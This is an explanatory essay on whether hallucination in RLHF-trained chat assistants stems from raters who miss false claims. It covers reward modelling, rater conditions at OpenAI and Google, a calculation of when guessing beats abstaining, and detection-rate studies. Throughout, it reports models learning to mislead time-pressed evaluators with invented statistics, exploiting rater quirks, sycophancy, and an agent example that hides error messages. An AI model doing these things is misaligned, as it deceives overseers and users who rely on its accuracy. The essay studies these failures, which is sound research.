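# Does hallucination in feedback-trained models come from raters who cannot check facts?

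## Hallucination and training on human feedback

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. They answer most everyday questions correctly, but they also make things up. In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three assistants "What does PGGB stand for?" and reported the answers in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude named a fund on the New York Stock Exchange, the "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund". DeepSeek, a Chinese assistant, gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers are wrong, and none of the assistants said it didn't know or asked where the letters came from.

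Each of these answers is a hallucination, which is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. The term also covers anything a model invents when working from a text the user supplied, such as a made-up detail in a summary. A wrong answer that the model marks as a guess is not a hallucination, and neither is gibberish.

Some of the three answers are easier to catch than others. The initials of the fund do not spell PGGB, so anyone who compares the name with the question can reject it at a glance. "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" fits the letters and sounds like statistics, so a reader has to know the field or look it up to reject it. The difference matters because developers pay people to judge such answers and then train models on the judgements, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). One explanation of hallucination is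 that these people could not tell the true claims from the false ones, so training rewarded whatever sounded right. Whether that could happen depends on how training uses their judgements.

### The training stages

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is still the clearest public account of the process. It describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Training for later assistants adds a good deal to this process, but the order of the stages is a fair guide.

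Before any human rates a model's output, the developer pretrains the model on a very large body of text to predict the next token, raising the probability of whatever token actually follows. Given the prompt "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on", an example from Kalai and colleagues, the pretrained model may well continue with a made-up date if the real one never appeared in its training text.

The next step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write them, and the training set had about 13,000 prompts.

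In the third stage, the contractors compared answers instead of writing them. For each of about 33,000 prompts, they ranked four to nine answers, most of them generated by the fine-tuned model. Ranking four answers yields six pairs, and ranking nine yields 36. People who do this work are raters, though Ouyang and colleagues call them labelers.

Raters cannot read every answer that the last stage generates, so the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to score answers in their place. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number that is higher for answers raters would probably prefer.

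Reinforcement learning is the last stage. The main model writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the main model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. InstructGPT went through 256,000 rounds of this on about 31,000 prompts, with only the reward model scoring the answers. Developers now often add reinforcement learning in which a program checks each answer against a known solution (answer-key training, often called RLVR). This works for sums or code with tests, but less well for open requests to explain something.

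### Where a missed error enters

The reward model rests on a formula that statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half. Under the formula, the difference between two scores equals the logarithm of the odds that a rater picks the first. The developer trains the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of −log P over all the pairs, where A is the rater's choice.

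Suppose answer A is a fluent paragraph on Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth, and answer B is "I don't know this abbreviation. Where did you see it?" A hundred raters compare the two. Twenty look the term up, find nothing and choose B. The other eighty do not look, and choose A because it seems to answer the question. The best-fitting gap between the scores is ln(80/20), or about 1.39, in favour of the false answer. Had eighty raters looked, the gap would have been 1.39 the other way. The missed error enters at this step, as a record of which answer the rater chose, and from there on it has the same standing as a sound judgement. (Real projects seldom ask a hundred people about one pair. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, the researchers usually collected a single label per comparison to get through more of them. The gap then builds up over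 many similar pairs.)

Reinforcement learning can widen the gap enormously. InstructGPT's training objective is the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned model, and the weight on that penalty, β, was 0.02. Ignoring a further term that Ouyang and colleagues added to preserve general skills, the optimal model gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability under the fine-tuned model times e^(r/β), where r is the reward. With a reward gap of 1.39, the odds of the false answer against the honest one grow by a factor of 4^50, roughly 10^30. Even a 55–45 split among the raters multiplies the odds by about 23,000. Actual training stops far short of this optimum, so these figures are not literal predictions, but the direction is right. If 55% of raters prefer the false answer, training pushes the model towards giving it nearly always, rather than 55% of the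 time. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method, already warned that its models had an incentive to exploit quirks of the labeling process.

Some bad labels work differently. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), a contractor who has rated models for several AI companies describes choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. If half of the hundred raters in the example chose at random, the split would fall from 80–20 to 65–35 and the gap from 1.39 to 0.62. Random choices shrink every gap towards zero. Missed errors are more damaging because they all favour the answer that sounds better to someone who has not checked.

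Raters often record more than which answer they prefer, but much of this information never reaches the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues had raters mark individual outputs for hallucination, yet fitted the reward model to the rankings alone. They also dropped ties, so the reward model was not trained on pairs that raters could not decide between. *WebGPT* (2021) trained a model to answer questions using a web browser. Its contractors could rate answers for unsupported information and coherence, but training used only their final overall comparison and treated "much better" and "better" as the same label.

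Agreement between raters is also weak evidence that they can spot false claims. InstructGPT's training raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time, which is respectable for this kind of task, but raters can agree because they made the same mistake. For example, two raters might both take the invented term "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" for a real one.

### How raters work

It is unclear whether the eighty raters could have looked up the facts. Companies publish little about whether raters can do this, and most of what is known comes from a few papers and leaked guidelines.

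OpenAI screened its InstructGPT raters for their ability to recognise sensitive content and for agreement with the researchers' own rankings, but did not separately test their fact-checking. While the raters produced the training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. It reversed this order only for the final evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues reprint the stricter instructions from those evaluations. Under these instructions, a truthful answer contains accurate information and does not mislead, and raters use their "best judgment" in hard cases, but there is no rule about looking anything up. A screenshot of the rating page shows the elapsed time but no visible limit.

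The order of priorities in OpenAI's instructions counts against the simple explanation that hallucination comes from raters who cannot check facts. A rater who spotted a false claim in an otherwise more helpful answer could follow the instructions and still rank that answer first.

Google's guidelines for Bard, the predecessor of its Gemini assistant, were more explicit. *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023) reports that some tasks had deadlines as short as three minutes, and that contractors without special expertise assessed answers on medication doses and state law. They were to look for misleading content using "your current knowledge or quick web search". For helpfulness ratings, Google told them, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check". In one worked example, an answer about Michael Jackson dated the film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of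 1988. Google knew the date was wrong, but its guidelines class the error as minor in that context.

Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating*, which draws on reporting by Insider, also describes short time limits for Google's raters, ranging from 60 seconds to several minutes. Some raters admitted to guessing on technical topics, and one described "three hours of research to complete a 60-second task".

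By 2025, some of Google's raters had to check facts. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces an investigation by the journalist Varsha Bansal, who interviewed ten current and former workers at GlobalLogic, a Google contractor. One of them rated answers for factuality (whether they were true) and groundedness (whether they cited accurate sources). Another at first had 30 minutes per task, and later 15, to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words per answer. Google had let raters skip prompts far outside their field, but it withdrew that option in December 2024. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* also describes this change. Raters then had to judge the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. One worker had to check the accuracy of answers on astrophysics and mathematics with, in his words, "no knowledge" of either.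 When two raters disagreed, they met to settle it, and in one worker's experience the more domineering person won.

Google told Alba that some of the workers may have been rating tone or presentation rather than accuracy, and it said in both 2023 and 2025 that the ratings do not directly affect its models. The ratings could still affect the models indirectly, through a reward model, but Google has not said that it uses them this way. The Google raters' accounts are therefore good evidence about the conditions of rating work but weaker evidence about the labels used to train any particular model. Not all raters are rushed, either. The raters for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* earned an hourly wage regardless of how many comparisons they finished.

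The most recent account, Cox's *Inside 'Project Lily'* (2026), describes OpenAI contractors who read a real user's prompt, summarise what the user wants, and then rate and critique a set of answers. The guide calls for "helpful and accurate assistance", among other qualities. OpenAI's projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors, who are not allowed to use AI in their work. Cox found that employers had dismissed several for doing so. The rule keeps machine judgements out of data that is supposed to be human. On a strict reading, it also requires raters to check an AI's claims without help from AI.

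### Abstention and calibration

The honest answer in the example, "I don't know this abbreviation", is an abstention, meaning that the model declines to answer or states that it does not know. Kalai and colleagues also count a request for more context as an abstention. Because an abstention gives no answer, a rater who has put helpfulness first may well mark it down, even though it contains no false claim.

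A model can abstain at the right times only if something in it tracks how likely it is to be right. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence, stated or implied, matches how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues use the standard example of weather forecasting. A weak requirement is that a forecaster's average predicted chance of rain should match the share of days on which it rains. The strict requirement applies to each level of confidence separately, so it should rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. For a language model, a correct answer takes the place of rain.

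Calibration alone doesn't make a model informative or stop it from stating falsehoods. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. A model that is 60% sure of an answer, and right in 60% of such cases, will still state a falsehood in the other 40% if it always answers and never mentions its doubt. To avoid this, it has to abstain or express its doubt, and training has to leave it some incentive to do so.

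Kalai and colleagues found in April 2026 that hallucination rates had fallen substantially since the early models, but that the best systems available still hallucinated. Stronger models have come out since, and as of late 2026 none has eliminated the problem.

A pretrained model given the phrase "PGGB stands for" will complete it, whether or not the completion is true. Contractors then write answers for the model to imitate, and raters rank its attempts. A reward model trained on those rankings scores answers that no rater has read. Finally, the developer chooses among the finished models partly by their test scores. Which of these stages first rewards the false answer?

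## The claim that raters' missed errors cause hallucination

A common answer is the comparison stage, where raters miss the error. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Raters miss many of the false claims in the answers they judge.
2. The reward model learns from their choices to score an undetected falsehood as it would score a truth.
3. Reinforcement learning moves the main model towards undetected falsehoods.
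4. Better checking would remove them.

A verification failure occurs when a rater rewards a false claim because they did not find out that it was false. Experiments have found many of these failures, though the rate varies considerably with the task. If the first three premises are true, missed errors are one cause of hallucination. Concluding that they are the main cause also requires the fourth premise, which someone can reject while accepting the other three.

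### Who has made the claim

The idea is older than ChatGPT. In *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), a paper from the AI company DeepMind, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues warned that a system rewarded for convincing people may end up deceiving them, because people are sometimes easier to convince with a simple lie than with a complicated truth. They count a false statement as deception only if the listener's response benefits the system, for instance by earning it more reward. Otherwise they count it as an error, and neither requires intent. In these terms, the claim about raters is that hallucinations are deceptions, which the model produces because similar false statements earned reward.

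*Truthful AI* (2021) argues that raters may label a false statement as true because it is complex and hard to evaluate, and the system may then learn falsehoods that earn high reward. It also argues that if feedback reliably penalises falsehoods, the system may learn to be truthful, which is the fourth premise. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) write in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* that models trained to produce text that people rate highly "may output errors that human evaluators can't detect". They add that the problem comes from the training objective rather than the model's abilities, so larger models alone probably won't fix it.

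*Epistemic Traps* (2026) turns the claim into a formal model. The assistant chooses between a fluent false answer and a truthful one that may sound less sure, and the reward model rewards each with some probability. Hallucination becomes a risk when the reward model does too little to penalise the false answer or reward the truthful one. The paper assumes, as widely recognised, that reward models often give higher scores to polished, confident text even when it is wrong, so it shows what follows from the claim but adds no evidence that the claim is true.

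OpenAI's account was less definite. When OpenAI (2022) launched ChatGPT that November, it admitted the assistant sometimes wrote plausible but incorrect answers, and it gave three reasons why this was hard to fix. During reinforcement learning there was "currently no source of truth". Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. Supervised training misled the model, because the ideal answer depends on what the model knows rather than what the human demonstrator knows.

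Only the missing source of truth concerns checking, and it does not establish that raters' missed errors cause hallucination. Training could lack a source of truth because raters could not find the facts or because OpenAI never asked them to look. The point about caution concerns what is lost when a model declines to answer. The problem with demonstrators arises in fine-tuning, before any rater compares two answers. The Decoder, reporting on a talk by John Schulman, who worked on ChatGPT, explains that the people who write example answers usually do not know what the model knows, so even a correct example can teach it to make things up. In the launch note, OpenAI also credited RLHF with "substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs", which is hard to reconcile with RLHF being the main source of the falsehoods.

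Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) make most of the points in this argument in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, but they do not quite connect them. They list hallucination among the faults that models still show despite RLHF. Elsewhere they point out that RLHF trains on human approval, so a model can exploit the difference between what is good and what people rate as good. For example, models can sound confident when they are wrong, and confidence can earn better ratings.

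Others think RLHF helps. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), RLHF can reduce the hallucination that supervised fine-tuning causes, because the model no longer has to imitate answers it did not produce itself. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) still describes the effect of RLHF on hallucination as debated.

### How a missed error becomes a habit

If raters do miss errors, the second premise looks almost automatic, since the reward model has only their choices to learn from. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, prove a version of it. In their model, a rater sees only part of what happened. Call the full state of affairs s and the visible part o(s). The rater forms a belief B about what the full state might be, and tends to prefer the option with the higher expected value under that belief. If G is the true value, then RLHF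 with unlimited comparisons learns, up to a constant,

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o(s))\, G(s')$$

Training on raters' feedback rewards how good a result looks to the rater, which may differ from how good it is. In one example, an assistant installs software and can hide the error messages. If raters see no errors and assume the installation worked, training teaches the assistant to hide them. An invented fact can go unnoticed in the same way, because the rater sees the sentence but not the facts that would make it true or false.

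Lang and colleagues also describe a special case that complicates the claim. If a rater knew exactly how the model behaves and reasoned perfectly, the gap between how good the model looks and how good it is would disappear, even if the rater observed nothing. For example, a rater who knew that a model invents nine out of ten of its expansions of obscure initials could prefer "I don't know" to "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" without looking anything up. Missed errors therefore cause harm when raters also trust the model too much. Lang and colleagues call the perfectly informed rater unrealistic, and blanket distrust would penalize true expansions along with false ones. Still, telling raters how often a model makes things up might partly substitute for checking.

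The reward model can also go wrong when the raters are right. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) reports that standard reward models increasingly overestimate rewards as inputs become less familiar. Their training data can include highly rated answers that they lack the knowledge to verify. For example, a careful rater confirms an obscure date and prefers the answer that contains it. The reward model cannot verify the date, so it may learn that answers with obscure dates score well. The paper's remedy is to arrange the data so that unfamiliar examples carry only low rewards. One way to do this is to sample answers from the pretrained model underlying the reward model and label them correctly. This fix requires accurate labels, but it also depends on which answers are labeled, which the fourth premise leaves out. *Proxy objectives in reinforcement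 learning from human feedback* (Schulman, 2023) describes the whole method as a chain of approximations, each of which can widen the gap between what developers want and what they get.

The third premise is less obvious than it looks. If truths and undetected falsehoods score alike, a model that can produce the true answer gains nothing by giving a false one. The incentive to give false answers arises when the model can't produce the true one, because a guess scores as well as the truth if the rater misses the error, while "I don't know" usually scores worse. Missed errors therefore explain guessing better than they explain false answers to questions the model could have got right. The exception is the case that worried Kenton and colleagues, in which the false answer scores higher than the true one because it is more convincing.

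Training can also make errors harder to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), evaluators with limited time accepted more wrong answers from models after RLHF than before it. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) give a reason to expect this in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*: penalising misbehaviour that supervisors catch also rewards subtler misbehaviour that they miss. If raters notice invented book titles but not invented page numbers, training removes the titles and leaves the page numbers. The detection rate (the probability that a rater identifies a false claim as false) then falls, even though raters are no more careless than before. Ngo and colleagues were mainly thinking of future systems that can reason about their own supervision, but selection alone is enough to produce the effect.

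The best support for the fourth premise comes from the same experiments on misleading answers. When the researchers replaced the flawed training reward with one for actual correctness, the model was correct more often and misled people far less often when it was wrong. Removing the flaw in the reward therefore helps on question-answering and programming tasks with known answers, but the experiments do not show how much of the flaw better human checking would remove.

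### Inability, lack of time and preference

The claim that raters cannot check facts covers several problems that need different remedies. Casper and colleagues distinguish four. First, people make simple mistakes because they lack time, attention or care. Second, they may lack information. Raters watching a simulated robot hand on a flat screen, for example, approved when it moved between them and an object, because they could not tell that the hand was not reaching for the object. Third, some tasks are too hard for people to evaluate even with full information and plenty of time. Fourth, a persuasive answer can mislead raters. Casper and colleagues think developers could address the first two problems within RLHF. They call the last two fundamental, meaning that a full solution would need some other method.

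A rater would miss the invented meaning of PGGB mostly for lack of time, since a few spare minutes with a search engine would probably be enough to make them suspicious. The same is true of many everyday hallucinations, such as a wrong date or a fund that does not exist. Some of Google's contractors had only three minutes for a task, so their work doesn't show what people can verify when they have enough time.

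But more time does not always lead to more checking. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied code reviews by contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline tasks, and they took a median of about 50 minutes per example. They still caught far fewer deliberately inserted bugs than CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI had trained to criticise answers. Although other contractors had designed the bugs to be subtle, the paper's main explanation is that the reviewers were less thorough and wrote shorter reviews. It ranks their occasional lack of specialist knowledge second, and the difficulty of spotting some of the bugs third.

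The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless". Where the critic reported a problem, contractors who read its critique found that it substantially lowered the answer's rating in 24% of cases. In a separate test without critiques, a second rater marked "flawless" answers down that far only 6% of the time. The comparison favours the critic, because it had already picked out the suspicious answers, but it suggests that many raters can recognise an error once it is pointed out. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), which announced the critic, describes the difficulty of spotting ever subtler mistakes as a "fundamental limitation of RLHF". That may well be true of expert work, but it does not fit the situation of a rater who has only three minutes to check an answer.

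Preference bias is a separate problem, in which a rater rewards a quality such as confidence or length even when the rater could see the answer's errors. *The Polite Liar* (2025) centres its account on this bias. According to the paper, raters mark down answers that refuse, admit uncertainty or say little, and they often choose a confident, slightly wrong answer over a hedged, accurate one. OpenAI's launch note also mentions that trainers prefer longer answers that look more comprehensive, but it gives this as a reason for ChatGPT's wordiness, not its false statements.

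Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, likewise attribute the part of hallucination that comes from RLHF to a bias: sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of the truth. They cite evidence that a model's internal activity can carry information about whether its statement is true, and that its output can still contradict that information. They also say that both people and reward models sometimes favour agreement over truth.

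It is often hard to tell whether a rater has a preference bias or has missed an error. *Style Over Substance* (2023) reports that judges preferred answers with factual errors to answers that were short or ungrammatical. They may have seen the errors and not minded, or good grammar may have made them less careful. We can't tell which from one overall rating. The paper recommends separate ratings for accuracy, helpfulness and language. These would help, because a judge who gives an answer a low mark for accuracy and still prefers it has shown a preference bias. Sycophancy makes bias and missed errors even harder to separate, because a rater who shares the user's mistaken belief will both like the agreement and miss the error.

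### When a guess pays

A small calculation shows how checking and scoring interact. Suppose a model's answer to a question is right with probability p. The rater accepts every correct answer and detects a wrong one with probability d. An accepted answer scores 1 point, a detected error loses c points, and abstaining scores a points.

A wrong answer earns 1 with probability 1 − d and loses c with probability d, so on average it earns 1 − d(1 + c). The expected score for answering is therefore

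$$p + (1-p)\,[1 - d(1+c)] = 1 - (1-p)\,d\,(1+c)$$

Answering beats abstaining when this exceeds a, which rearranges to

$$p > 1 - \frac{1-a}{d(1+c)}$$

The table gives this threshold for several combinations of checking and scoring.

| Detection rate (d) | Cost of a detected error (c) | Score for abstaining (a) | Answering pays when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
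| 0.35 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | below 0 (always) |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If raters catch every error, a caught error loses 1 point and abstaining earns 0.3, the model should answer only when it is more than 65% likely to be right. If raters catch half the errors, the threshold drops to 30%, so the model should answer many questions that it will probably get wrong. If they catch only 35%, the threshold reaches zero. A made-up answer with no chance of being right then earns an average of 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.3 points, the same as saying "I don't know".

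Training can reward guessing even when raters catch every error. If wrong answers and abstentions both score zero, the threshold is again zero, and any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. This is binary grading, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) blames for much of the hallucination that persists in current models.

Poor checking and poor scoring are therefore separate causes, and their effects compound. The threshold in the first row of the table is 0.65. Halving the detection rate lowers it to 0.30, and so does removing the penalty for detected errors while keeping checking perfect. Making both changes lowers it below zero, so the model does best by answering everything.

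Heavier penalties could in principle make up for poor checking, much as a large fine deters people from dodging fares when inspectors are rare. At a detection rate of 0.5, raising the cost of a detected error from 1 to 3 restores the threshold of 0.65. The catch is that raters also reject true claims by mistake. If they do so with probability f, lower than d, the threshold becomes

$$\frac{d - k}{d - f}, \qquad k = \frac{1-a}{1+c}$$

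With f = 0.1, the higher penalty raises the threshold to about 0.81, and the model withholds many answers that are probably right. CriticGPT brings a similar risk because it reports imaginary bugs as well as real ones. But OpenAI's difficulty with caution can arise even when raters make no mistakes. With the perfect checking in the first row, a model that is 60% likely to be right should still abstain, and six in ten of the answers it withholds at that confidence would have been correct.

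Real raters rank answers instead of scoring them, so c and a must be inferred from their choices. OpenAI's instruction to InstructGPT's raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness probably lowered both. Google's leniency about the wrong date for *Moonwalker* is a clear example of a small c. The calculation also assumes that the model has a usable estimate of p, and it leaves out the option of labeling an answer as a guess. If raters accepted hedged answers, the model could be useful without bluffing.

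### What the claim predicts

The explanation from missed errors can fail in at least four places:

1. Hallucination should be rare before human feedback and rise once the model trains on raters' choices. If a model already invents facts after pretraining, the habit came from somewhere else, though RLHF could still strengthen it.
2. Among questions on which the model is equally unsure, it should bluff more where checking costs more. With the scoring in the first row of the table, a model that is 40% likely to be right should abstain if raters catch 90% of errors, because the threshold is 0.61. If they catch 30%, it should always answer.
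3. Giving raters good evidence should produce a model that hallucinates less, even with the same scoring instructions. If raters mainly reward confidence or length, evidence should make little difference.
4. Under perfect checkers, hallucination should almost disappear.

The second prediction needs the condition that the model be equally unsure. Obscure facts are hard for raters to check, but they are also hard for models to learn because they seldom appear in the training text. If models invented more about minor towns than about capital cities, either explanation could account for it.

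The third prediction also depends on how answers are scored. If detected errors and abstentions both score zero, better checking cannot raise the threshold above zero, so evidence might not help even if raters had been missing errors. McAleese and colleagues assumed, without testing it, that better checking leads to a better model, because training separate models with and without critiques was too expensive. They cautioned that critics may introduce consistent biases, which could make the training worse.

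Answer-key training bears on the fourth prediction because the program that marks the answers is the closest thing to a perfect checker in wide use. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) found much more hallucination on three tests, including the question-answering test TruthfulQA, after large-scale reinforcement learning or after fine-tuning on long chains of written reasoning. The paper suggests that the cause is a reward that depends only on whether the final answer is correct.

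This result looks bad for the claim about raters, but missed errors could still explain it. The program checks only the final answer, so it never detects false statements made on the way to a correct one, and they don't reduce the model's reward. Some of the models in the comparison had learned by imitating the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained with reinforcement learning, so a theory about rewards can explain their errors only indirectly. The pattern itself is not settled either. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports growing evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more, but continuing debate over whether this holds for models that go through all the later training stages. A cleaner test would check every factual claim in an answer and vary only the reward for "I don't know".

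## How many false statements human raters catch

Measuring how many false answers raters catch takes two sets of labels. Ordinary raters judge the answers under working conditions, and then someone more careful judges the same answers to establish which are false. Comparing the two sets shows how many false answers the raters missed, but not why. They may have lacked knowledge, evidence or time, or been swayed by the style of the answer.

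The best-known experiments date from 2023 and 2024. Developers have since replaced the models used in them, so the exact percentages are outdated, though the findings about people are probably less so.

### Crowdworkers and assertive answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, asked crowdworkers to mark errors in answers from five language models, which had summarised news articles, described products and explained how to do everyday things. The researchers then carefully annotated a sample of about 300 answers themselves. They also varied the style of the answers with instructions that the crowdworkers could not see. The models were instructed to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", to sound cautious and unsure, to use simple language, or to use complex language.

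The table gives the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, leaving out answers that refused the request.

| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers | Crowdworkers' figure as a share of the researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
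| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

Without any instruction, crowdworkers found about a fifth as many faulty answers as the researchers did. The assertive answers had slightly more errors by the researchers' count, but crowdworkers reported only half as many. Whether the language was simple or complex made little difference to what they reported.

The last column is only a rough detection rate. Some of the crowdworkers' marks may have been false alarms, in which case they caught even fewer of the real errors. But the researchers used the most common verdict from about four people for each answer, which hides an error that only one of the four noticed. If four raters each had an independent 30% chance of catching an error, the combined verdict would register it only about 22% of the time, counting a tie as half. The researchers who set the standard also knew what they were testing,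 and they admit that their own labels are not strictly unbiased.

Lack of time probably explains much of the gap in the first row. Crowdworkers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but the job paid £0.60 per pair of answers. Median earnings were more than £13 an hour, so a typical worker probably spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error. The comparison between cautious and assertive answers is better evidence about style, because the pay and instructions stayed the same. It is still imperfect, because cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, so they were also quicker to check.

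In an earlier part of the study, a separate group gave 900 answers an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score more than any other fault, and factual errors lowered it much less. This is close to the worst case for honesty in the calculation of when guessing scores better than abstaining, because abstaining scores low and a wrong answer loses little. Like other overall ratings, these scores don't show whether raters missed errors or had a preference bias.

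Later work has similar findings but doesn't separate the causes any better. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that evaluators relied heavily on an answer's length, formality and number of citations, and that they reported overwhelming cognitive load. Overloaded evaluators may judge by style because they have no time for anything else.

### Evaluators with three minutes

The experiments in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* come closer to separating the causes. For the question-answering task, 35 evaluators saw a passage of about 5,000 tokens, a question about it, two possible answers, and a model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgements, and the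 researchers had already dropped recruits who were careless or simply agreed with the model.

The next table shows how many wrong answers the evaluators did not accept. It slightly overstates how many they caught, because it counts "not sure" as a rejection.

| Task | Reward used in training | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Model of human judgements on this task | 59% | 35% |
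| Question answering | Model of general chatbot preferences | 53% | 30% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 70% | 52% |

Lack of knowledge cannot explain why evaluators accepted wrong answers in the question-answering task, because they had the passage, and panels of three to five people with no time limit had determined the correct answers from it. Lack of time must explain some of these errors, since few people can read 5,000 tokens closely in three minutes. But evaluators guessing at random would have accepted only half of the wrong answers. After RLHF, they accepted 65% to 70%, so the model's arguments were misleading them. One argument that convinced an evaluator relied on invented statistics.

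The earlier calculation assumed that raters catch every false statement. With the lowest detection rates in the table, 30% and 35%, the same calculation no longer gives "I don't know" an advantage over a made-up answer.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's review of the code has cast doubt on how far ordinary RLHF causes this decline. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports that the reward model in the question-answering experiments did not receive the passage. The model being trained received a version cut so short that, in about 86% to 88% of cases, it lacked the information needed to settle the question. Because the reward model couldn't check the answers either, training could teach the model little except how to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer base model and let it reason before answering,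 accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. With the newer model but without the full passage, accuracy stayed close to chance.

The critics reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study, so the measurement of what evaluators missed under time pressure still stands. The finding that RLHF made them miss more is much weaker evidence about how developers actually train assistants, at least for question answering. The rerun also gives some support to the idea that better checking would help, because a reward model that could see the evidence pushed the main model towards correct answers.

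### Checking one claim at a time

People do better when they have one claim to check and can look it up. Much of the evidence comes from research on automatic checkers, which researchers test against human verdicts. The best-known checker is SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024 and compared with human annotators. SAFE splits a long answer into single facts. A language model then writes Google queries for each fact, five by default, and decides whether the results support it.

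Such comparisons depend on what the human annotators may consult. In FActScore, an earlier test built on biographies, they could use only preset Wikipedia pages. To avoid this limit, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) let three annotators use the whole internet to check 786 facts from generated biographies in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. SAFE agreed with the majority of the three on 84.5% of the facts. The paper's own cheaper checker, which tries Wikipedia first and searches Google only if that fails, agreed on 89.3%. FActScore's automatic checker, which looks at a single Wikipedia page, agreed on 70%. It rejected the true claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate* because the page about one of the film's actors did not mention it.

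The majority verdict counts as the truth here, so these figures cannot show whether SAFE is more accurate than people. The annotators were fairly consistent, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.77, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They could still share mistakes, but it would be surprising if people with a search engine and one short claim to check at a time missed four errors in five, as Hosking's crowdworkers seem to have done. Working conditions are a more likely reason for the crowdworkers' misses than ability.

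Improving those conditions is expensive. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), Niwa, Yamada and colleagues had three professional annotators check 1,913 claims from language models' answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. Checking a claim from scratch cost about $7.50. The answers contained 11.3 claims on average, so checking a whole answer cost roughly $85. Hosking's crowdworkers had earned £0.60 for two answers.

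Even then, the professionals could not settle 29% of the claims, although they had about nine pages from vetted sources to consult for each. Of the claims they could settle, 21% were false. When two other annotators received 50 of the claims with the passage that had decided each one, all three sets of labels agreed 94% of the time, so the hard part was apparently finding the evidence. The unsettled claims are the clearest case of misses that come from a lack of knowledge, because haste or a persuasive tone is unlikely to make a professional mark a claim as undecidable.

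### What reward models pick up

A reward model can sometimes detect a false claim that the raters missed, because it usually starts as a pretrained language model and has learned facts from that training. The second premise, that the reward model scores an undetected falsehood as it would score a truth, is therefore too strong if taken literally.

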